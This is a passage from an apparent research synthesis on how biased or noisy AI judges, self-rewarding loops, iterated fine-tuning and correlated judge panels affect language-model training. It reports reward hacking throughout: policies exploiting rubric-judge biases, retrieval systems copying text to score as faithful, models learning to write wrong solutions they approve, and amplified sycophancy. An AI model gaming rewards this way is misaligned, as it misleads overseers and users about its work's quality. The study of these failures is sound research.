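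Some systematic false positives are harmless. In one programming experiment from the same synthesis, gaps in the unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. The policy did not learn to exploit the gaps over 800 steps.

A judge's error rates can also change without any trigger phrase, because the policy's answers get better. The synthesis cites a judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. This comparison involved no training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) shows a related effect during training, although its judge learned alongside the policy. The judge's accuracy on the policy's current outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on older outputs stayed high.

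An average mark is even less informative than J because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a judge put a system's accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. But it had rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of only 0.58.

### Retrieval systems that learned to copy

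A retrieval-augmented system fetches documents and writes an answer from them. Developers often grade such systems with a reference-free judge, which has no answer key but may check whether the retrieved text supports the answer. A system can score very well on that criterion by copying the retrieved text word for word, even if it doesn't answer the question.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained systems on easily computed word-overlap measures that stand in for the judges' criteria. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, standard training lowered average accuracy from 0.51 to 0.21, counting only answers that a system stated itself. Across twelve retrained systems, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (r = −0.74). With only twelve systems, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.92 to −0.29 if the systems are independent. A reference-free judge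 would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

As with "Certainly" and "python", the damage from copying depended on what it replaced. Accuracy fell when a system copied text instead of answering, but copying after the answer left the answer intact and only added clutter. Another habit, repeating the question in a marked section, did not reduce accuracy.

A common countermeasure, penalising bad formatting, increased copying. In Nagori's comparison, which used six matched random seeds, systems trained with the penalty copied text 99% of the time, compared with 27% when the only countermeasure was to clean up the outputs. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used score, also missed part of the problem. It returned no result for 28% to 41% of answers from the systems that copied most, compared with 4% to 7% before training, so its averages left out many of the affected answers.

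The rewards in this study came from word overlap, so it doesn't show that a policy would find the same loophole when trained on the judges' own scores. But the copying appeared in three model families and with every tested weighting that rewarded overlap. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained on their own verdicts, which they reach without a reference answer.

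Reference-free rewards can work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. The model gained 4.65 points on MATH-500, and the gap between reward and truth stayed stable during training. But the judge was overconfident on 1,758 problems that the model mostly got wrong at first, giving an average probability of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17.

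### How far this carries over to preference labels

The results for random noise carry over best. In the earlier formula for preference labels flipped at rate ρ, the factor 1 − 2ρ corresponds to J, and it also reaches zero when half the labels are flipped.

The results on systematic errors are harder to apply to preference annotators, because an annotator's bias usually adds to a response's score, whereas the planted triggers overrode the verifier's verdict. Once every response contains "Certainly", the flawed verifier accepts all of them and the policy has nothing left to learn from. An annotator that adds one point for a list still scores the better of two answers with lists higher, since both get the bonus. Training can therefore keep improving quality even once the policy always writes lists, as long as the annotator keeps labelling new responses.

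A reward model carries a different risk from a verifier because its score has no upper limit, so a policy may keep raising its score by writing ever longer answers. A verifier's reward can't exceed 1, so a policy that already receives the full reward gains nothing by pushing the same behaviour further. Nobody has run a matched experiment to measure which of the two effects matters more.

Training with rubrics lies between the two settings. A judge marks an open-ended answer against a list of yes-or-no questions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in such a judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. This fits the arithmetic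 results, where the outcome also depended on the kind of bias and not just on its presence.

With open-ended answers, even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies on medical and scientific questions and used three leading models from different families to check the results. Training with stronger judges reduced the exploitation. But judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with a strong judge, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts.

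J is defined only for responses that are either correct or wrong, so it has no equivalent for errors of this sort. Even for checkable tasks, Gupta and Joshi found no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random noise. A developer who trains on preference labels therefore can't use the threshold at J = 0 to set a safe level of bias.

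## Do biases grow when models are trained on their own output round after round?

Most of the experiments so far trained a policy once, against a fixed annotator or verifier. Developers often repeat the process, so the output of one round can shape the training data of the next. This can happen in three kinds of loop. A model can train on its own text. It can train on its own judgments of its answers, which researchers call self-rewarding. Or a new model can train on labels from an older one, for example when a developer uses last year's model to annotate data for this year's.

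### Why a bias might grow, and why it might not

The argument that biases grow comes from research on iterated learning, which studies how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on a theorem that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 about chains of Bayesian learners. These learners combine the data they see with a prior, the expectations they start with. If each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the influence of the original data gradually fades and the chain converges to the prior. Ren and colleagues (2024) applied this result to language models and concluded that self-training strengthens the biases in a model's prior.

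Suppose a base model leans towards lists as if it had already been trained on ten responses, eight of them with lists. A developer fine-tunes it on 100 responses, half of them with lists, and it then uses lists in (8 + 50) / (10 + 100) = 52.7% of its responses. If each later round fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on 100 responses from the previous round's model, the average share reaches 68% after ten rounds and eventually 80%, the base model's original rate. Larger samples slow the drift. With 1,000 responses per round, the share is only 53% after ten rounds.

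Over successive rounds, a habit's frequency moves towards the base model's prior, whether it starts above or below it, so a habit that the base model rarely shows will fade. For the same reason, restarting each round from the base model can remove a habit that came from fine-tuning but can't remove the base model's own biases.

Outside data limits the drift. If people write ten of the 100 responses in every round and use lists in half of theirs, the share of responses with lists settles at 65% instead of 80%. If they write fifty, it settles at 55%. Research on model collapse, the loss of rare outputs and of quality when models train repeatedly on their own text, supports this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping real data in the mix can prevent model collapse.

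Guo and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. Among other things, they measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With ordinary starting text, this measure rose to 0.47 in the first three rounds and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With artificially regular text, it started at 0.52, peaked at 0.54 and fell to 0.33. Two very different starting texts therefore led to nearly the same result, as the theory predicts.

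The researchers also tried discarding 30% of the passages in each round. The decline stopped when they discarded the passages that scored worst with a separate model, which checked whether a reader could recover the content, but not when they discarded passages at random. Both filters removed the same amount of text, so the separate model's judgments explain the different results.

Model collapse also affects labels, because no reward can bring back a kind of response that the policy has stopped producing.

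### *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*: seven implanted traits

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models an unusual trait and then trained each new version on output from the last. The seven traits were:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
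- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- misalignment, taught through risky financial advice
- pessimism about NVIDIA's shares

GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to twelve questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the model that first received the trait.

The team compared three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates chat answers; document training, in which it imitates free-form text like that found on the web; and DPO.

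| Training | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded, with rare growth |
| Documents | Initial model | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents | Previous round's model | No growth |
| DPO | Initial model | Little or no growth |
| DPO | Previous round's model | Strong growth for bliss and lucky, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |

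With chat answers, growth was rare and depended on small details. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40, but when the first model had learned from 26, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round. Larger samples kept traits steady. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in one experiment it persisted for twenty rounds without growing. The document runs were similarly sensitive. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but stayed level or faded with 50.

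Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds to repeat the chat runs in which a trait had grown. When they reused the model that had first received the trait, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 repeats, while the other traits grew in only 7 of 110.

When the team also retrained that first model, growth recurred in 1 of 170 repeats. This may understate how often growth occurs, because many of the retrained models never properly acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of training examples from 14 to 16 raised the score from 5% to 40%, the lowest and middle of the team's five target levels, so a different seed could easily leave a model with no trait to amplify.

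Traits grew much more reliably with DPO. The rejected answers in every round came from the initial model. The preferred answers came from a dataset that showed the trait in the first round, and from the newest model in each later round. The lucky trait grew in every main run with at least 80 pairs per round. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came instead from the model two rounds back.

Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method trains the model. Imitation copies the previous model, usually with some loss. DPO pushes the model towards the previous model's answers and away from the initial model's, so it can go further than either. These pushes can add up when the weights are kept from round to round, but keeping the weights isn't enough by itself, since document training without restarts produced no growth.

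These DPO rounds always treated the newest model's answer as the preferred one, even if it was worse, and no annotator compared the answers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a steady preference for the newest model, but not whether an AI annotator would have that preference. Some annotators might reject mystical answers to practical questions, and the trait would then shrink. The DPO experiments also used only one model, with four billion parameters, and at most a few hundred pairs per round.

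As a trait grew, the text often deteriorated, and one lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on amplification, because a developer would notice and discard such a model. But in most of the lucky DPO runs, the coherence score stayed high as the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter. Models with amplified sycophancy after chat training also stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication, so developers can't rely on broken text as a warning.

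### A gender gap that grew despite restarts

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a bias already in the model. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds, each on biographies written by the latest version. In the continuation setting, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so on average about half of each text was still human-written. In the examples setting, it received three real biographies and wrote a new one.

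The researchers measured bias by asking the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy on men and on women. The table gives the root mean square of these differences across professions, in percentage points. The human-text control has one fewer round.

| Training text | Start of each round | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
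|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Previous model | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continuations | Previous model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations | Same starting model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| From examples | Previous model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| From examples | Same starting model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

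All four gaps rose in the first round on synthetic text, while further training on human text left the gap about where it was, so repeated training on biographies can't be the sole cause. Existing patterns became stronger. When training continued without restarts, the model's accuracy on nurses was 9 points higher for women than for men before the loop and 43 points higher after five rounds.

One of the gaps later shrank, but this may be only because the model became less accurate and made more mistakes about both men and women. By the fifth round, its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, and it scored 24.6% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

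Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap in the continuation setting had already widened while the MMLU score had barely moved from 42%. The later declines in MMLU are weaker evidence of damage from synthetic text, because the score also fell to 35% in the human-text control. The measurements are also noisy, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little. In the continuation setting without restarts, the gap for physicians went from 29 points in the first round to 5 in the third, 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth.

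Restarting from the base model did not prevent growth here, although it did in the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the gender gap was already 10.3 points in the base model, before training on any biographies, so each restart brought it back, whereas the researchers had added the bliss and luck traits in the DPO experiments, so restarting removed them. Iterated learning predicts this difference, but the two studies also used different models, amounts of data and measures of bias, so the comparison is only suggestive.

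### When the model judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model writes several answers to a prompt and then scores them. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round. A bias in the model's scoring can therefore change the answers it learns to write, and the same training can also change how it scores.

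Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical guarantee for a simplified version. Instead of asking the model for a verdict, they use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer as that answer's reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, each round squares the odds between two answers. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This happens even if the second answer is right, because the reward contains no information about which is correct.

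The guarantee concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer with a probability of at most 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

1 / (γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

after T rounds with n pairs each. Here κ₀ is the average of one divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite answer, so it is high if the model is unsure. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

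- The set of models that training can reach includes the optimal one.
- In every round and for every prompt, the model gives its favourite answer with at least probability c.
- The favourite always leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability.
- The KL weight β is small, at most on the order of 1/√n.

Fu and colleagues interpret the shrinking second term as a safeguard against a flawed starting model amplifying its own biases, but the term measures only how unsure that model was, and a model can be confidently biased. Extra rounds also improve the bound less than the formula suggests, at most halving it. Because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first.

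*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to a question. Accuracy improved at first. Later, the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a model answer questions about its own solutions and used the replies as the reward. Accuracy rose and levelled off, then fell sharply late in training as the model learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Including the correct answer in the evaluation for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also avoided it, but the model remained as easy to fool when judging its own solutions.

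A model can also filter its own output before training on it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) repeatedly trained code models on their own programs with no review, review against fixed outside criteria, or review by the model itself. A useful filter slowed the decline in quality. The paper also proves that self-review becomes equivalent to no review if a model accepts its own output.

Suppose, for example, that 30% of the programs are bad. A filter that accepts 90% of good programs and 30% of bad ones reduces the bad share to 12.5%. A model that accepts 95% of both kinds has a J of zero, in the terms used for verifiers, and leaves the bad share at 30%.

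### Does the judge itself become more biased?

These experiments mostly track the policy, so they can't show whether the judge's bias grew or the policy got better at exploiting a bias that stayed the same. Researchers have to test the judge after every round to find out which happened.

*J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model it scores and tests the judge on RM-Bench, a fixed set of response pairs, some of which put the better content in the plainer style. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, which removed 18% of its errors. It improved most on the pairs where the worse response was more polished, so its preference for polish became weaker. A judge in such a loop therefore doesn't have to become more biased. However, RM-Bench doesn't contain the model's newest answers, so a fall in accuracy on those could go undetected.

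Other results suggest growth but measure something slightly different. Roe and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that language models became more fluent but also more partial to their own writing when they repeatedly refined their own output. Zhou compared two judges on the same 1,920 answers to programming problems. When the judges' verdicts decided which of 16 answers to pick, Qwen3-1.7B overrated its own answers by 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no inflation, and the larger Qwen3-8B overrated them by 0.38. Zhou measured this only once, not over a series of rounds, and the larger model may simply be a better judge.

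### What separates the loops that amplify

Whether a bias grows depends largely on whether each round keeps the previous weights and whether the annotator's bias follows the policy's. The formula for the optimal policy shows how these factors combine. Let L be the change in the log-odds of some feature, such as a list, compared with the initial model. A fixed annotator gives the feature a bonus of b points, while an annotator that follows the policy gives it λL, where λ describes how strongly a model's writing habits affect its preferences when judging.

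| Annotator | Each round restarts from the initial model | Each round continues from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | L stays at b/β | L grows by b/β per round |
| Follows the policy | L is multiplied by λ/β per round | L is multiplied by 1 + λ/β per round |

In the earlier example of a fixed annotator with a 60% preference for long answers, one round at β = 1 took the policy from 50% long answers to 60%. If every round restarts from the original policy, the share stays at 60%. If every round continues from the last, the KL penalty limits only the change within each round, and the share reaches 98% after ten rounds even though the annotator has not become more biased. One round at β = 0.1 gives the same result.

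When the annotator follows the policy, continuing amplifies the bias whenever λ is positive. Restarting stops the growth only if λ is smaller than β. For example, with restarts at β = 0.1, the bias halves each round if λ is 0.05 and doubles if λ is 0.2. A negative λ would mean that a model scores its own habits lower when it judges, which would tend to counteract the bias.

The calculation assumes that every round reaches the optimum, which the DPO experiments probably did not. Always preferring the newest model's answers to the initial model's corresponds to λ = 1. Even at β = 0.4, the highest value that Roe and colleagues tried, a trait measured in log-odds should then have grown 2.5-fold per round despite the restarts. It hardly grew at all, presumably because one pass over at most 160 pairs is far too little training. When they used 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, scores rose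 slightly before levelling off in the second round. Restarting may therefore give less protection in a full-sized training run than in these small ones.

In the third kind of loop, each new model learns from an older model's labels. This loop belongs in the restart column if the new model starts from fresh weights. Its outcome depends on λ, which none of these studies measured. Familiar wording seems to explain much of annotators' preference for their own model family, which suggests that λ is often positive. However, Hahm and colleagues found that biased labels passed only part of a habit to a different model. Generations can also be linked by more than labels, since OpenAI's goblins reached a later model's training data as text.

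## Can several AI annotators correct one another?

When a model judges its own answers, no other annotator can catch its mistakes. Developers can add a check by having a panel of AI annotators label each pair of answers and taking the majority's choice. This helps less the more often the annotators make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote can do

Suppose three annotators each pick the worse response 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, exactly two err on 9.6% of pairs (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and all three on 0.8% (0.2³). The majority is therefore wrong on 10.4% of pairs, about half as often as a single annotator.

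Now suppose that the three annotators are all right or all wrong together on a random 60% of pairs and err independently on the rest, with a 20% error rate in both cases. The correlation between any two annotators' errors is then 0.6, and the majority is wrong on 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10.4% = 16.2% of pairs. If they always err together, the majority is wrong on 20% of pairs, the same as a single annotator.

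A formula from survey statistics summarises the loss. For n annotators whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

This is the number of independent annotators whose average score would be as precise as the panel's. It approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at ρ = 0.6 even a thousand annotators are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong | Effective number, three | Effective number, nine |
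|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 2.0% | 3 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 16.2% | 12.8% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |

### What happens to a shared preference

These error rates don't distinguish random noise from bias, which matters more for training. Let q be one response's lead in quality, in Bradley–Terry points, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the bonuses that three annotators give it for some feature, such as a list. Some developers use a unanimity filter, which keeps only the pairs on which all annotators agree. If the random parts of the verdicts are independent, the annotators' odds multiply, and the log-odds of a kept label are

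(q + b₁) + (q + b₂) + (q + b₃) = 3 · (q + average bonus)

A reward model trained on the kept labels therefore learns the average of the three biases. If only one annotator gives lists a bonus of 0.9 points, the average bonus is 0.3. Biases in opposite directions cancel, but averaging does not reduce a bias that all three annotators share.

The factor of 3 also makes the labels more decisive. If each annotator picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the longer answer wins 77% of the pairs the filter keeps, compared with 65% in a majority vote without a filter. The preference for better answers grows by the same factor, so the bias doesn't grow relative to it. But with the filter, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is the one a single annotator's labels would produce at β = 0.033, so a developer who adds such a filter may need a stronger KL penalty.

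A majority vote among verifiers can protect completely against a flaw or not at all, depending on how many of them share it. Suppose a certain phrase makes a flawed verifier accept any answer. If one of three verifiers has this flaw and the other two judge correctly, they outvote it and reject a wrong answer containing the phrase. If two have the flaw, the wrong answer always passes.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

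Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, a model saw a contradiction where the majority saw none, which looks like a shared bias.

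On this dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two others, the best member was clearly more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% versus 77.7% and 91.2% versus 88.7%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. The effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where models choose between two responses, as they do when they label preferences.

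Any group of annotators will tend to fail together on hard items. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. Human disagreement is a rough guide to which items are hard for models, so the true share could be larger. People's errors are also correlated, but less than models' errors are. The effective number of human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets.

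Larger panels have hardly done better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three datasets and found that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. Together, the models' votes reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people would.

*SynthAVE* (2026) uses a panel of AI judges to check synthetic labels for online shopping. Across 21 judge configurations, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Choosing a different family therefore helps more than changing the prompt, but much of the correlation remains.

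### Are better models more alike?

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so raw agreement says little about shared errors. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), while two with 50% accuracy match in this way on only 50%. An adjusted measure divides the excess over this chance level by the largest possible excess:

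(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models that are each 90% accurate and match on 91% of questions score 0.5, as do two models that are each 50% accurate and match on 75%.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to treat two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

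*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for accuracy by considering only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, where random choice would give 13%.

The same researchers estimated how accuracy and having the same developer affect how often two models share wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the higher accuracy added 5.0 points and having the same developer added 6.6. A team that picks the strongest model from each of three companies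 may therefore get annotators that tend to make the same mistakes.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions with fixed answer keys, which could exaggerate the similarity. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would share wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. Where the key is wrong, accurate models that agree on the true answer would also count as sharing an error. These false errors would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of the most accurate models, which make the fewest real ones.

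*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a still higher correlation on a different task. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

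That figure doesn't carry over to preference labels. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so chance in the outcome affects every model's error in the same way. Three forecasters who all gave heads a probability close to 50% in a series of coin tosses would have almost perfectly correlated errors without any shared bias.

### Two kinds of judge, the same mistakes

If similar design causes similar errors, a panel could mix different kinds of model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in September and October 2026 on texts that people had already rated. They compared three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

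The test covered the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of seven datasets with graded scales. Three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected figure would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. A general tendency to mark too low would raise both figures, so it can't explain the gap. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies were nearly as likely to repeat Jev's errors (94.8%).

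Some of these errors may not be real mistakes. In datasets with several raters per text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts where the raters disagreed. All the models also received the same descriptions of the criteria, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed. In that case, the instructions would be the common cause of the errors, and using different models would not remove it. Any annotation panel whose members all use the same rubric faces this risk.

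No combination of the judges' votes clearly beat the most accurate judge. In simulated cascades, a decision model handled the texts it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. With the three original language models, these cascades gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, but they often cost less than half as much as the best language model.

### Training favours the errors that a panel shares

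A correlation measured before training can understate the problem, because a policy learns to produce whatever the panel rewards. An error that all members make earns the full bonus, so it spreads faster than an error that only one member makes, which earns a small bonus at most.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found signs of shared errors in groups of reward models for summarisation. When one reward model picked the best of several summaries, others from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it. Reward models from a different pretraining run were a better check. Combining reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it.

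An annotator also tends to favour a policy that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

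A policy may also learn less from an annotator that resembles it. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where their errors were less similar to the smaller models' errors. However, differences in accuracy explained much of this association. When the researchers controlled for them, the correlation between error similarity and improvement weakened from −0.85 to −0.35.

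### Preference leakage

A judge can be related to a policy through the policy's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study what happens when one model writes the examples on which a student model trains, and the same or a related model then judges the student. Preference leakage is the undeserved advantage that this gives the student. The researchers distinguish three relationships between the model that writes the data and the judge:

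- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They then compared these student models in pairs on two standard sets of questions, with their teacher models as judges.

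The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. Both teachers judge the same answers, so differences in quality largely cancel. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

The table shows the scores for Mistral students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

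| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a first student learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second student. The judge still favoured the second student almost as much as if it had taught that student directly. The low score in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, since they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a judge that guesses more often shows any preference less strongly.

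Leakage was also high between Llama and Gemini (16.4% for the Mistral students), but close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1%). The score measures only differences between two judges, so a score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly. They could both overrate the same style.

The advantage seems to come mainly from style. When asked, the judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

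Leakage was much weaker when the teacher supplied only preference labels. The score was 5.2% for DPO on those labels, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on the teacher's own text. But most policies are fine-tuned on example answers before any preference training. If another model wrote some of those answers, that model is a poor choice of annotator for the preference stage. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of synthetic text in the training data, with no clear safe level.

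Such relationships are hard to trace, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Perplexity's Decider is an exception. Its published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same model family, was one of the three judges that repeated the Decider's errors.

### What panels still achieve

A panel can protect a developer from choosing a bad annotator. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models' individual accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, and the panel reached 72.0%, about the same as the best model. This is useful to a developer with no human labels, who can't tell which of the nine is best. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat each of its members, although its 21 configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The main exception is a panel with one outstanding member, because the weaker members can outvote it.

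Choosing judges whose errors differ can improve a panel further. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy but made much the same errors as others on the panel. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd but made different errors. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and its errors became more varied. A developer needs some items with trusted labels to make such swaps.

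Panels can also flag doubtful items. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) built training data for a reward model that scores grammar corrections. They had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compare pairs of corrections, and kept a pair only if all three models preferred the same correction.

To check the filter, four people judged 50 pairs with unanimous labels and 50 with split ones. At least three of them agreed on 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones. Their choice matched the models' unanimous label in 24 of those 31 pairs (77.4%) and the models' majority label in 11 of those 19 (57.9%). With so few cases, the difference between these match rates could be chance (p is about 0.14 in a simple test). The evidence is better that the filter selects pairs people also find clear, although people reached no consensus on 19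 of the 50 pairs it kept.

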